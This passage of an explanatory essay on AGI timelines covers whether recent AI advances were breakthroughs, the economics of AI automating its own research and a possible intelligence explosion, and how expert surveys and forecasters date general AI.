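The question was also ambiguous. TechSpot paraphrased it as adding computing power and data to existing models, but "current approaches" could also include reinforcement learning, tools and memory. Someone who expects a single missing idea to arrive next year would also give the same answer as someone who thinks the field needs to start again. The result is good evidence that only a minority of the researchers who answered were confident in scaling, but it can't be used to estimate how many ideas are missing or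 how long they will take to find.

### Were the last breakthroughs really breakthroughs?

Both sides can cite recent history because they describe it differently. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* reports that Hassabis expects AGI to need one or two more "transformer-level breakthroughs". The *transformer*, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design behind nearly all language models.

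Earlier language networks processed a text one word at a time and carried forward a compressed summary of the previous words. By the end of a long sentence, the summary might no longer include the sentence's subject. A transformer can use the previous words directly when it processes each word, through a mechanism called *attention*. During training it can process all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could train much larger networks on much more text.

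Whether the transformer was a conceptual breakthrough depends on what would have happened without it. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to older networks, and the 2017 paper dropped those networks and kept attention. Improved versions of the older design now perform nearly as well as transformers at moderate sizes. With enough money, developers might have used that design to build something like ChatGPT, in which case the transformer saved time and computing power but was not essential.

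Reinforcement learning for reasoning is just as hard to classify. Reinforcement learning itself is decades old, and researchers had known since 2022 that models do better when they write out their steps. OpenAI then combined the two. Chollet considers the result a breakthrough because years of enlarging the earlier models had hardly improved their scores on his test. Amodei can describe it as scaling, since his hypothesis always included finding an objective that keeps working as training grows.

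Sutskever calls pre-training a big breakthrough. He says it consisted of realising that one recipe of data, computing power and network size gives reliably better results when developers use more of all three. So he counts the discovery that scaling works as an idea, although people now contrast scaling with ideas.

A forecast depends heavily on which advances count as breakthroughs. Someone who counts the transformer, large-scale pre-training and trained reasoning sees three between 2017 and 2024, or about one every three years. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that rate, and two more are needed, one after the other, the chance of finding both within ten years is about 85%. Someone who counts only the transformer sees one in the 14 years since 2012, and the same calculation gives about 16%.

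Even someone who counts none of the past decade's advances in AI as breakthroughs has no reason to be pessimistic, because in that case the field has progressed this far without one and may not need one now. General AI is far off only if new ideas are both necessary and rare, or if the missing ones are harder than those of the past decade.

There is some evidence that they are harder. The rate of breakthroughs is a poor guide to when someone will solve a particular problem. Researchers in 2012 were not trying to find the transformer in particular, and any of a dozen other advances would have satisfied them. But a system that learns on the job needs a solution to one particular problem, the tendency of networks to forget old knowledge as they learn, which psychologists demonstrated in 1989. If each of the 37 years since then counts as a failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives about a 21% chance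 of a full solution in the next ten. This estimate is probably too low, because few people worked on the problem for most of that time and it now has the attention of the largest companies. The estimate also doesn't allow for a workaround that makes a solution unnecessary.

A prediction is better evidence than a label applied afterwards. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already published the key paper. He now says that the big thing was language models, which the public discovered around the start of 2023, and that the key paper was the transformer paper of June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea that it would be language models.

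His prediction was too vague to show whether scaling is enough or new ideas are needed, but it was right about the delay. Brooks also describes a longer chain of work, from the first mathematical model of a neuron in 1943, through the standard version of 1960 and the networks that learned to recognise images, to the success of deep learning in 2012 and language models a decade later. An advance that looks sudden to the public may have taken researchers many years, and the paper behind the next advance may already exist.

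A more decisive prediction would specify an ability and a set of methods in advance. Suppose a company puts an AI system in an insurer's claims office for six months and compares it with a newly hired person. The system may use a transformer, reinforcement learning before it starts work, and unlimited notes, but its weights must stay fixed. If it learns the office's unwritten rules as well as the person does, Amodei was right that continual learning is unnecessary. If it succeeds only after someone finds a way to update the weights safely, Hassabis was right. If both approaches fail and a system built around LeCun's or Sutton's ideas succeeds, the one whose ideas it used was right about the foundation.

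Sutskever doesn't believe that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and that claim can be tested. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they did up to 2024, they will be a hundred times as large as in November 2025 by about the end of 2028. If AI systems still can't learn a new job by then, that would be strong evidence for his view, provided that everyone had agreed beforehand on what learning a job means.

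### Ideas before money

McCarthy asked for 1.7 Einsteins, then 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $35 billion at today's consumer prices, so 0.3 of it would be about $10.5 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest almost 70 times that amount this year, about $725 billion, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results in 2026. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. Russell's multiple of more than 150 is larger because he counted three years of spending.

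The comparison is loose, partly because the American economy is far larger than it was in 1945, when $2 billion was nearly 1% of annual output. The same share today would be about $280 billion. McCarthy's 0.3 of a Manhattan Project would then be about $84 billion, and the four companies are spending only about nine times that. Much of their money also pays for data centres that serve customers, some of whom don't use AI, whereas nearly all of the Manhattan Project's spending went towards a single goal.

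Sutskever's account of the past decade partly supports McCarthy's order. AlexNet, the program that made deep learning famous in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he thinks equal about two of today's. In both cases a few people developed an idea fairly cheaply, and the enormous spending came later.

But the money also helped researchers find out which ideas were good. Sutskever says that in the 1990s some people had pretty good ideas but couldn't demonstrate them because their computers were too small. Patel suggested to him that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that researchers adopted it as they saw it work with more and more computing power. Training models to reason is an even clearer case. It works only on a model that has already learned a great deal from expensive pre-training, so even an Einstein who had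 thought of it in 1977 could not have tested it.

So periods of new ideas have alternated with periods of spending, and McCarthy was wrong to expect one period of discovery followed by one of engineering. His warning could still apply to the next step. Sutskever complains that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room", so everyone began doing the same thing and there are now "more companies than ideas". Russell told New Scientist, as quoted by TechSpot, that it was misplaced to invest so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand what is going on.

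The spending nevertheless makes it cheaper to test new ideas. A researcher with an idea for how a network can learn without forgetting needs only a few dozen chips for the first experiment, and no longer needs a government to build her a laboratory. If the experiment works, several companies already have the computers to try the idea on a large model. In that respect, the industry has built most of McCarthy's Manhattan Project before knowing whether it has all the breakthroughs it needs.

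## Could AI systems make the remaining discoveries themselves?

Many missing breakthroughs mean a long wait only if researchers keep making them at today's pace. If researchers make one breakthrough every ten years on average and need four in sequence, the chance of finishing within ten years is about 2%. If AI made research five times faster, the chance would rise to 73%. If only one breakthrough were missing, the same speedup would raise the chance from 63% to 99%. With faster research, people who disagree about the number of missing breakthroughs would therefore disagree much less about the date.

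McCarthy accepted in 2007 that AI might one day improve itself. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers. It says that many in the field expect AI to outdo every earlier technological revolution because they think it will automate AI research.

### How the loop works

AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that once an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this doesn't follow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

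In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use Good's term for an acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The group includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture.

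Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's computers could do the work of roughly 20 million researchers, while the leading companies now employ researchers in the thousands. The 20 million figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will exist and will cost no more to run than today's models.

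The loop speeds up only if each improvement increases research capacity by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, that each doubling of their quality doubles a company's research capacity, and that the first doubling takes six months. If the second needs one and a half times as much work as the first, it takes 6 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 4.5 months at the doubled capacity. If it needs three times as much work, it takes nine months.

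| Doubling | Months, if each needs 1.5 times the work of the last | Months, if each needs 3 times the work of the last |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| Third | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 2.5 | 20.3 |
| Fifth | 1.9 | 30.4 |
| All five | 18.3 | 79.1 |

Five doublings make the systems 32 times as good. The growing loop takes a year and a half to achieve this, and the fading loop takes about six and a half years. The fading loop never stops improving the systems, but the improvement keeps slowing unless the company adds chips or people.

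Economists summarise the difference in a number, r, the percentage by which software improves in the long run when research effort grows by 1%. A fully automated loop speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. In the example, r is about 1.7 for the growing loop and 0.6 for the fading one. Chan and colleagues cite a study of three areas of AI research with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Using that study's averages and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

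That calculation depends on shaky estimates, as they acknowledge. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for r extends well below 1, where the loop fades. The study measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each area, and it covered years when computing power was growing fast, so it may credit researchers with gains that came from more chips. But most such estimates also ignore what developers achieve after pre-training, which would make r too low.

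The example also leaves out research time that a larger workforce can't shorten. In the growing column, the total stays below 24 months however many doublings are added, which would mean infinite progress within two years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such runaway growth is impossible unless the time to complete the loop once rapidly approaches zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company might still make each new model a bigger advance than the last, or keep improving one model without retraining it from scratch. A minimum training time therefore rules out infinite progress but leaves room for a great deal of acceleration.

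### How much of the research do AI systems do now?

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which may be too generous. But a constant bias would also have inflated the earlier figure, so it can't easily explain such a steep rise.

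Claude's share of the code that Anthropic approves rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Research has sped up by much less than this might suggest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review now holds up the work because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Engineers know this problem as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 55% as long as before. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take half as long as before.

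OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's typical researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents' work a day, and its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer workdays in total than humans had worked.

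eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many artificial colleagues each researcher has. An agent that runs all night and fails adds as much to the figure as one that succeeds. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and planning still made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

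The agents do save researchers trouble. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down. Staff report that agents are very good at fixing such problems. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding the sessions so that it can work on other improvements.

### Can they have the ideas?

An intern can be very useful without having an idea that changes the project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can have such ideas. It used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One question was how a language model's personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of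 data receives data unlike its training data.

Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra money for chips. They did all the engineering themselves. They searched the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

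The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' two papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and much like their own early ones, but the agents did worse once those hypotheses failed. In the second project, the agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had looked for could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

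The agent could consult AI reviewers, and its own reviewer rejected every draft and raised many of the objections that Nguyen made later. The agent responded by qualifying its claims but never went back to look for a better approach, though it finished with nearly 60% of its budget for model use unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated this project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new agent found more realistic data but otherwise failed in much the same way.

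Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues admit that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Both companies have released stronger models since. The test is still good evidence about the models of mid-2026, because the graders complained about basic faults and METR found a similar weakness in November, when it judged that none of the newer models' designs for AI tests were useful.

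Some evidence also suggests that models' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that human researchers and Claude made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, while models released in 2025 did so only half the time. Researchers need to choose good next steps as well as research programmes, though choosing a next step is easier.

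Mathematics provides much better evidence that AI systems can find new ideas. In August 2026, Axios's *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported OpenAI's claim that Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theory. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

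In November the blogger thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version of the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A Lean check makes a gap in the reasoning very unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture. If they do, it will be hard to argue that AI systems can't contribute to the most important discoveries.

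We can't infer from AI systems' success in mathematics whether they can find a new learning method. A mathematical question is usually fully stated at the start, and a computer can check an answer with very little computation, so a system can fail thousands of times and keep the one attempt that works. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' test had to decide what would count as an answer and whether their evidence was strong enough, and they made most of their mistakes in those decisions.

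### Has progress begun to feed on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the loop is now. They measure models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Research effort and training efficiency have each roughly tripled every year in recent years, so they assume that 1% more effort makes training about 1% more efficient. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Raising the index by one point therefore takes about 15% more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point increases effort by at least that much.

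They compare this with a 2026 survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers estimated their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' productivity is also only one part of research effort, which includes chips and experiments as well as labour.

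But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. If the true gain was only twofold and also came from those eight points, each was worth about 9%. The calculation makes it fairly unlikely that the loop had been sustaining itself since early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest models. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point is rising. Chan and colleagues, using an earlier version of the same study, agree that AI has not reached the threshold and think that newer systems are probably getting close.

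The loop depends on real research. If Naam is right that agents are improving much more slowly at real research than on METR's test tasks, forecasts based on those tasks overstate the loop's strength.

The two groups' calculations also differ on what would happen after full automation. If 1% more effort makes software 1% better, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, r is 1. The pace of progress would jump when millions of AI researchers started work, then stay steady. With the average figures Chan and colleagues use, r is about 1.4 and progress would keep accelerating. Nobody has data good enough to distinguish 1 from 1.4, partly because companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Both groups want companies to disclose this.

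A limited supply of chips could stop the acceleration even if r is well above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into the final training of its models. A million AI researchers who share the same chips can't run a million times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues say the available data suggest that better software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but that it might if small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. They consider the evidence mixed. One reason to doubt that small experiments are reliable is that some inventions, such as the transformer, bring large gains when developers have a lot of computing power for training but relatively small ones when they have little.

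News since October suggests that AI is contributing more to its own improvement, though much of this news is second-hand. METR reported from inside Anthropic on the pace of work there, and many forecasters responded by expecting faster progress. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they were right to do so but should have done it months earlier, because the companies had already been describing the same pace. In *2027*, another blog, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI gave a new model, Astra 6.2, a "High" rating in November for its ability to improve AI. The blog also quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. Brin also described Google's researchers and models as working together on the next models, so by his account people are still involved.

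### Which discoveries would come faster?

Faster AI research might not shorten the wait for every missing idea equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with improving AI programs, from the broad abilities that most other work requires. They think progress in the narrow abilities is more likely to accelerate in the near term, because a computer can score the results. This acceleration might also come in spurts. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, and once agents have made that improvement, they need to find a different one.

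They also think that agents might be much less effective at finding breakthroughs that let a model learn efficiently in a new environment, but they allow that agents could find such a method by accident. A system optimizing only for test scores might hit on a way for models to learn from far fewer examples and update their weights during use. Efficient learning in a new environment is very close to what Hassabis and Sutskever say is missing.

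AI systems are quite well suited to researching part of the problem of learning on the job. The 1989 experiment in which a small network forgot one set of sums as it learned another would take a modern computer seconds to repeat. An agent could try thousands of learning rules on small networks like that and keep those that cause the least forgetting. A company would then need a large training run, lasting weeks or months, to find out whether a promising rule also works in a leading model. It would also have to put the model in a claims office to find out whether it can learn the unwritten rules there, and wait, because the second flood victim may not make a claim for another two months. An AI laboratory could therefore find the right idea within days and still need most of a year to confirm it.

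## What dates do experts give, and why do they differ?

People who agree about what AI systems can do today still disagree by decades about when general AI will arrive. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers who had published on AI when they expected AGI, which it defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while 4% thought it impossible. All the respondents were given the same definition, so differing definitions can't fully explain their disagreement.

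### Surveys, panels and individual forecasts

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061. Grace and colleagues report that this date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 one. In the latest survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 but published only in September 2026, the date was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

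Most of that change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT made AI famous. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. This difference would be odd if respondents based their HLMI date on their dates for specific tasks, so many were probably reacting to a feeling that the whole field had sped up.

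The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Experts put thought into their answers, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For the panel, AGI means a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

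On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, nearly 2,000 people have forecast an answer to each of two questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one concerns "weakly general" AI, a single system that can, among other things, pass a version of the Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one also requires the ability to assemble a complicated model car. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) says the site's median for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020. TechBullion misreports the 2023 survey's median as 2040, so its figure for 2020 is only a rough guide.

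The AI Futures Project has moved its dates later since publishing its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In February 2026, the scenario's authors expected AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Lee's comparison, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), lists lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's April 2026 forecast of 2028 for an AI that can take over an AI company's coding.

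The heads of AI companies give the earliest dates. In January 2025 Amodei said that "by 2026 or 2027" AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The table gives his later statement and those of Elon Musk, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, all from TechBullion. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, said in May of that year that machines might overtake people in 5 to 20 years, but that he had little confidence in the estimate. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives a full probability distribution for when AGI will arrive, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

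| Source | Date of answers | What is forecast | Conditions | Median or stated date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2016 | Every task (HLMI) | No major disruption to science | 2061 | 10% by 2025 |
| AI Impacts | Mid-2022 | Every task | Same | 2060 | 10% by 2029 |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | Every task | Same | 2047 | 10% by 2027, 80% by 2110 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task | Same | 2042 | For every occupation, 2098 |
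| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI at the level of top professionals | Arrival before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 | Experts: 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI; first general AI | None stated | August 2028; October 2032 | For general AI, 25% by 2029 (early 2026) |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | None stated | 2029 to 2031 | 22% "already exists", 4% "impossible" |
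| AI Futures authors | February 2026 | AGI | None stated | 2029 to 2032 | The authors differ among themselves |
| Alexander | Undated | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None stated | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 |
| Hinton | May 2023 | Machines that overtake people | None stated | 2028 to 2043 | Little confidence |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | None stated | About 2035 | None given |
| Hassabis | Early 2026 | AGI | None stated | About 2030 | None given |
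| Amodei | January 2026 | AGI | None stated | Within a few years, possibly by 2027 | None given |
| Suleyman | February 2026 | Human level on most professional tasks | None stated | February to August 2027 | None given |
| Musk | January 2026 | AGI | His company's computing power keeps growing | End of 2026 | None given |

The table makes experts seem to expect general AI sooner than they do, because the firmest sceptics seldom name a year. LeCun and Marcus mostly argue that the present method is wrong, and Russell has not replaced his 2019 estimate of eighty years.

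80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five kinds of forecaster and finds that all of them have moved their estimates earlier in recent years. It considers none of them especially reliable, and concludes that their forecasts don't establish that AGI is coming soon but don't rule it out either.

### Tasks, occupations and actual use

Small changes in the definition can move a date by decades. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some respondents estimated when machines could do every task, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation. The combined median for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. In December 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Yet an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too.

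Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had also just considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and had named an occupation they thought machines would take over last. Imagining a surgeon's whole working day may well make automation seem further off than thinking about "tasks" does. The occupations they named as last were most often in computing and mathematics, where AI has since made some of its fastest progress.

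The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median probability for each year instead of the average. He got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, though he is very unsure that the median is better than the average. One set of answers can therefore support a 50% date of 2047 (tasks), 2073 (his combined estimate) or 2116 (occupations). He found that people had reported the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date.

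He also recommends never reducing the survey to a single year, because doing so hides how much the researchers disagree. In his analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Dates also differ because some people mean the year when AI could do the work, while others mean the year when it actually does. *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and even odds that at least another ten years will pass before it does half of them. An economist who judges the arrival of general AI by employment figures could therefore give a date in the 2040s while accepting the 2034 estimate of what the technology will be able to do.

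### What the question assumes and how it is worded

The expert panel's 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert puts the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. In the same way, the panel's 25% chance by 2039 becomes about 20%, and its 75% chance by 2065 becomes about 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, about midway between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance is about 62.5%. These figures are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different experts.

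The question is also whether more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. After the argument over Astra in September, it's easy to imagine a system meeting the definition for several years before a majority accepts that it does.

Experts' dates can also differ because some are asked for a year and others for a probability. When AI Impacts asked about HLMI, it asked half of its respondents for years and the other half for probabilities. In 2023 the combined forecast of those asked for years reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040, while the forecast of those asked for probabilities reached it after 34 years, in 2057. The raw answers differed in the same direction. The median respondent asked for years put even odds at 20 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 30% chance within 20 years.

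Nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives both wordings equal weight. Its 2047 estimate combines the forecasts of two similar groups of researchers, which were 17 years apart only because the question was worded differently.

The people who run a survey can also misinterpret its answers. An early question to the expert panel described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first treated the answers as the probability of each scenario, and revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. Panelists could all expect a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" while being nearly certain that rapid progress won't happen.

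### Who is asked, and when

In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They probably don't know more or less about neural networks than the others, so the gap suggests that local opinion affects the answers.

The gap between the company heads' dates and the expert panel's is about twice as large. Suleyman's latest date, August 2027, is 23 years before the experts' conditional median. His definition is easier to meet, because it covers "most" professional tasks and doesn't require AI to beat the top tenth of each profession, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

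Company heads know about models that nobody outside has used. They also need investors to fund the next ones, and predicting an early date helps with that. AI Impacts can't easily correct for the lack of inside knowledge in its surveys. It draws its sample from people who publish at conferences, and it says in its latest report that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. It invited 19,874 people to take the December 2024 survey and received 1,580 usable responses.

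A financial interest can't explain all the early dates, however. The AI Futures forecasters and Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, do not sell AI models. But they belong to a community that worries about AI, and people listen to their warnings more if the danger is close. Superforecasters have less at stake, and their forecasts have also moved much earlier. In a 2022 tournament, they gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. Their 2026 answers imply a chance of more than 40% by that year, although the definition has changed.

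The month in which experts answer matters more than it used to. The panel replied in April and May 2026, four months before Astra came out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort per human workday in mid-August and 5.7 by November. People who answered in December 2024 could not have known that anything like this was coming. AI Impacts' newest date was 21 months old when it was published.

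### A missing idea does not always mean a late date

People who think present methods are enough should, other things being equal, give earlier dates. Amodei doubts that machines need continual learning and says AGI may come by 2027. Karpathy thinks they do need it, along with several other things, and gives a date of about 2035.

But many researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough evidently still expect it soon. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of the researchers said AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought present methods were sufficient, and 26% thought they might be. Yet 66% said AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Since 52% and 66% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the respondents must hold both views. (A few of them may think the breakthrough has already happened.) The survey had only 103 respondents, so the exact percentages mean little.

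Such people can still disagree widely about the date because they may differ on how many ideas are missing and how much AI will speed up the search for them. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI systems will carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, and they think even full automation of AI research within the next few years should be taken seriously. Alexander says one of the biggest gaps in his own forecast is how fast AI will improve itself, since the process might accelerate enormously or stall for lack of computing power.

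He gives equal attention to the opposite possibilities. Written notes may be a poor substitute for memory, and a shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow progress more than he expects. He also keeps some probability for dates after 2045 because he might be wrong about everything. Forecasters who leave out the chance of being wrong about everything will have ranges that are too narrow.

### How recent forecasts have fared

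Nobody can yet check a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but many smaller forecasts about AI can now be checked. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared some of them with what happened. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

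In August 2025 Todd predicted that the best system would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. The best score reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but the best system reached 53% in 2025. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

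One forecast was nearly reached before the survey closed. When the panel began answering on 20 April 2026, METR's longest time horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon that the Forecasting Research Institute gives as three hours and six minutes. Other accounts give a slightly higher figure. By the Institute's figure, the longest horizon rose in 18 days by 84% of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months. The Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

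Experts' largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, AI was expected to solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In 2025 the expert panel disagreed over whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions chosen in 2000, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis would both count as solutions if mathematicians confirm them.

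The 2054 date also casts some doubt on AI Impacts' date for HLMI. Taken together, the respondents expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042, but to need another 12 years to solve a problem of the kind that human mathematicians sometimes solve. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since no human worker can solve such a problem on request. But each respondent sees only a few of the tasks, and nobody has to make the answers consistent.

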